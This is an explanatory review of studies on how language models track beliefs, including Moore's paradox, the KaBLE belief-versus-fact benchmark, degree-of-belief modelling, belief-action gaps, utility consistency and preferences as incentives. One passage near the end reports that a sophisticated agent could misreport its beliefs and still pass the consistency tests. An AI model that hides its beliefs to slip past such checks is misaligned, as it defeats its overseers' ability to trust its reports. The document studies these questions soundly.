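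Recall also seems to explain how models handle a sentence made famous by the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences. The models generally accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences did not raise acceptance. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

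The researchers then checked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described a speaker whose evidence shows that it is raining but who believes that it is not. When asked what she could say, the models answered that she would say it is not raining. But when asked who might have said Moore's sentence, they included her. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their reasoning, so they probably applied a rule from their training text.

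If several couriers have to infer from each other's movements which rooms are free, their designer cannot rely on a language model's score on textbook puzzles, because each courier sees only part of the building. The designer can test the model on what each courier actually sees, or leave the reasoning to a program that eliminates possible worlds. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, so newer models may do better, but they need the same kind of test.

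### Keeping a user's belief apart from the facts

An assistant also has to keep track of what its user believes, even when the user is wrong. If the owner says, "I believe room 4 is free," while the courier's camera shows a meeting there, the courier needs to record both the owner's belief and the meeting to foresee that the owner is about to walk in.

The KaBLE benchmark tests whether language models recognise a speaker's stated belief, using questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues first ran it on 15 models in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). The version published in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 per cent less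 likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. When the belief was somebody else's ("Mary believes that…"), the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones.

The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT they believe humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes humans use. ChatGPT replies that the idea is a myth.

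These models are now old. More recent scores come from *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, August 2026), which tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. Doubting a false statement agrees with the facts, so the models were more likely to confirm an attitude when it was correct.

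This suggests that the models were instead answering whether X is true. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models checked the facts in 43 per cent of answers. On false statements, those answers were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. When the researchers added an instruction not to check the facts, average accuracy on false statements for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48 to 81 per cent. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37 per cent.

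The models can usually report a user's belief, but only when clearly asked. A designer can include this request in the prompt, but the models were still wrong about one time in five when it was included. The study did not cover the strongest closed models or conversations of more than one turn.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Whether a language model has beliefs of its own depends partly on what counts as a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave that question open and test whether a model acts as if it has degrees of belief. If it does, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about the same claim.

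Their September 2026 study uses 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the unknown is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it is whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. In the third, it is which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked the model 16 questions:

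- Three ask how likely the unknown is, as a number, as a range and on a verbal scale.
- One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient.
- Twelve ask for a decision on stated terms. Four give a probability above which to act, four give the costs of the two possible errors, and four offer a bet.

The last twelve questions form matched sets. In one set, for example, the first question includes an instruction to act if the probability of an event is above 20 per cent. In the second, missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the third, a bet wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. If p is the probability, acting is the better choice in the second and third questions when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 20 per cent.

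The statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the degree of belief. The model's stated probability is z on average, with some random variation. For each yes-or-no decision j, the probability P that the model acts satisfies

ln(P / (1 − P)) = αⱼ + βⱼ ln(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0.

Each question has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every case. They set the value of z at which the model is as likely to act as not, and how abruptly it switches from not acting to acting as z rises. If that value is 0.2 and βⱼ is 3, the model acts 8 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and 98 per cent when z is 0.5. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, so a good fit would mean little.

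The researchers estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's answers to some questions and predicted its answers to the others. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and the judgements from the decisions.

The researchers measured success by concordance, which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weak ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more complicated curves, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even for a type of question or a domain that the researchers had left out when estimating the curves.

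A designer does not need all 16 questions to measure such a belief. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. These models also came close to acting at the stated threshold, however the question expressed it. Weaker models did not, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when, for example, the question was about a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent.

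The model's belief depends on the text in its context as well as on its training. The researchers had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. In formal terms, the reasoning has become part of the agent's local state. Two copies of the same courier may therefore disagree about room 4 after seeing the same picture.

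Every unknown in the study has two possible values, and each question calls for a single decision. So the results do not show that one coherent belief state guides an agent that must work out which of 40 rooms is free, or one that keeps receiving evidence over a long job.

### Why other studies find a gap between belief and action

Other researchers have found that models' stated beliefs do not match their actions. A 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues compared the direction of models' bets with their stated beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, and Smolin and Wilder cite it as evidence of inconsistency.

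Yamin and colleagues developed a stricter test that does not require knowing the model's utilities. If a model's stated probability of illness reflects all the evidence its diagnosis uses, the diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient is ill once that probability is known. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, diagnoses some of them and clears the rest. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than those it cleared, its decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

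This test covered four medical tasks and four model setups: GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, but Llama's stated probabilities left out more information than the others' did. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Only one combination clearly failed a second test, which checked whether the models' decisions moved consistently in one direction as their stated probabilities rose.

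These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's, partly because the studies tested different models. Both found the gaps smaller in stronger models, and Smolin and Wilder included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

They also apply different standards. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so refusing looks like a contradiction. In Smolin and Wilder's analysis, the model may just need a higher degree of belief, say 0.7, before it accepts such bets. If it always applies that threshold, its decisions are still easy to predict from z, even though they don't follow the odds it was given.

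The third reason is that a stated probability can be an imprecise report of a stable belief. A model may round both 27 and 33 per cent to 30 but still make different decisions in the two cases, and it would then fail the stricter test. Yamin and colleagues also asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. If the model reasons differently in each, some mismatch is likely even when each decision fits the reasoning behind it.

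The designer of a courier built on a capable model can reasonably treat the courier's stated probability that room 4 is in use as a good but imperfect guide to what it will do next in the same conversation. The owner's limit of one in fifteen requires more precision. Ordinary code that compares the stated probability with 1/15 will apply the limit exactly, whereas a language model that reads the limit in a prompt may not. The designer still has to check that the probabilities are accurate, because a model can act consistently on false beliefs. Passing these tests doesn't prove honesty either, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

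### Do the answers fit a utility function?

The utility axioms give a similar test for preferences. In January 2026, *Sparks of Rationality* gave models sets of choices designed to test the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by how often its decisions satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than those that did not. *Sparks of Rationality* concludes that using non-reasoning models in economic settings is unfounded, because they often fail basic requirements of rationality.

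Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, chose between gambles and sure payments almost exactly by expected monetary value. But it strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance to a chance of unknown size, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. Its attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however favourable the odds. A designer who gives an agent a cautious personality may therefore change its utilities as well as its tone.

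A language model's choices can be orderly even when the amounts of money it gives are not. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) tested these amounts in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes, then asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

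A model's answers about what a person would pay should be consistent. Suppose the model says a person would pay up to $500 for a flight listed at $400, and up to $450 for one listed at $300. The first flight leaves a surplus of $100 and the second a surplus of $150, so the second could cost $50 more before the person became indifferent between them. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much more the second could cost, no single utility function can produce all three answers. This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy, which is a common simplification.

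The researchers asked each question 15 times and used the averages, so random variation does not explain the results. They divided the questions into nine groups and let each item have any value. Even so, no model's answers fitted a single utility function in all nine groups, and five of the six models failed in every group. The best-fitting function's typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The two kinds of question implied opposite choices in 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

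The models' answers are judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they are not direct evidence of what the models themselves prefer. But if an assistant estimates its owner's utilities by asking a language model, the estimates will depend on how the assistant words its questions. People's answers to such questions also depend on the wording, and the study did not compare the models with people, so it is unclear whether the models did worse than the owner would have.

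### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may not predict what the model does in other situations. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in June 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*).

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving animals of different species (such as 60 giant pandas or a number of some other animal), saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, and political policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each area. The functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, and never less than 88.9 per cent.

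The models then wrote essays, reports on technical incidents and summaries of grant proposals, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing which outcome the prompt had named.

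| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An added plea for strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the description of the writer's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from the 50 per cent expected by chance. A preferred outcome did not reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort helped in 25.

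The other rows rule out some simple explanations. The judges could detect better work, and the models could produce it. The harmful causes made the work worse, so promises in the prompt could affect the models' output. Larger differences in utility did not improve the work, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people led to no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

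An agent that maximised the fitted utility and believed the promise would have worked harder for the better outcome. The models could have improved but did not. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or their training may have taught them to respond to what the user asks for and ignore most rewards. In either case, the utility function describes the models' answers to one kind of question and is not a general account of what drives them.

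The owner of a courier should therefore ask for careful work directly instead of offering it a reward. A worrying ranking is weak evidence that an agent will pursue what it ranks highly, but it shouldn't be ignored, because Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models and goals could still appear in situations they did not try. They also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. An owner who lets the courier decide which charity gets the unclaimed parcels should find out beforehand how it ranks the charities.
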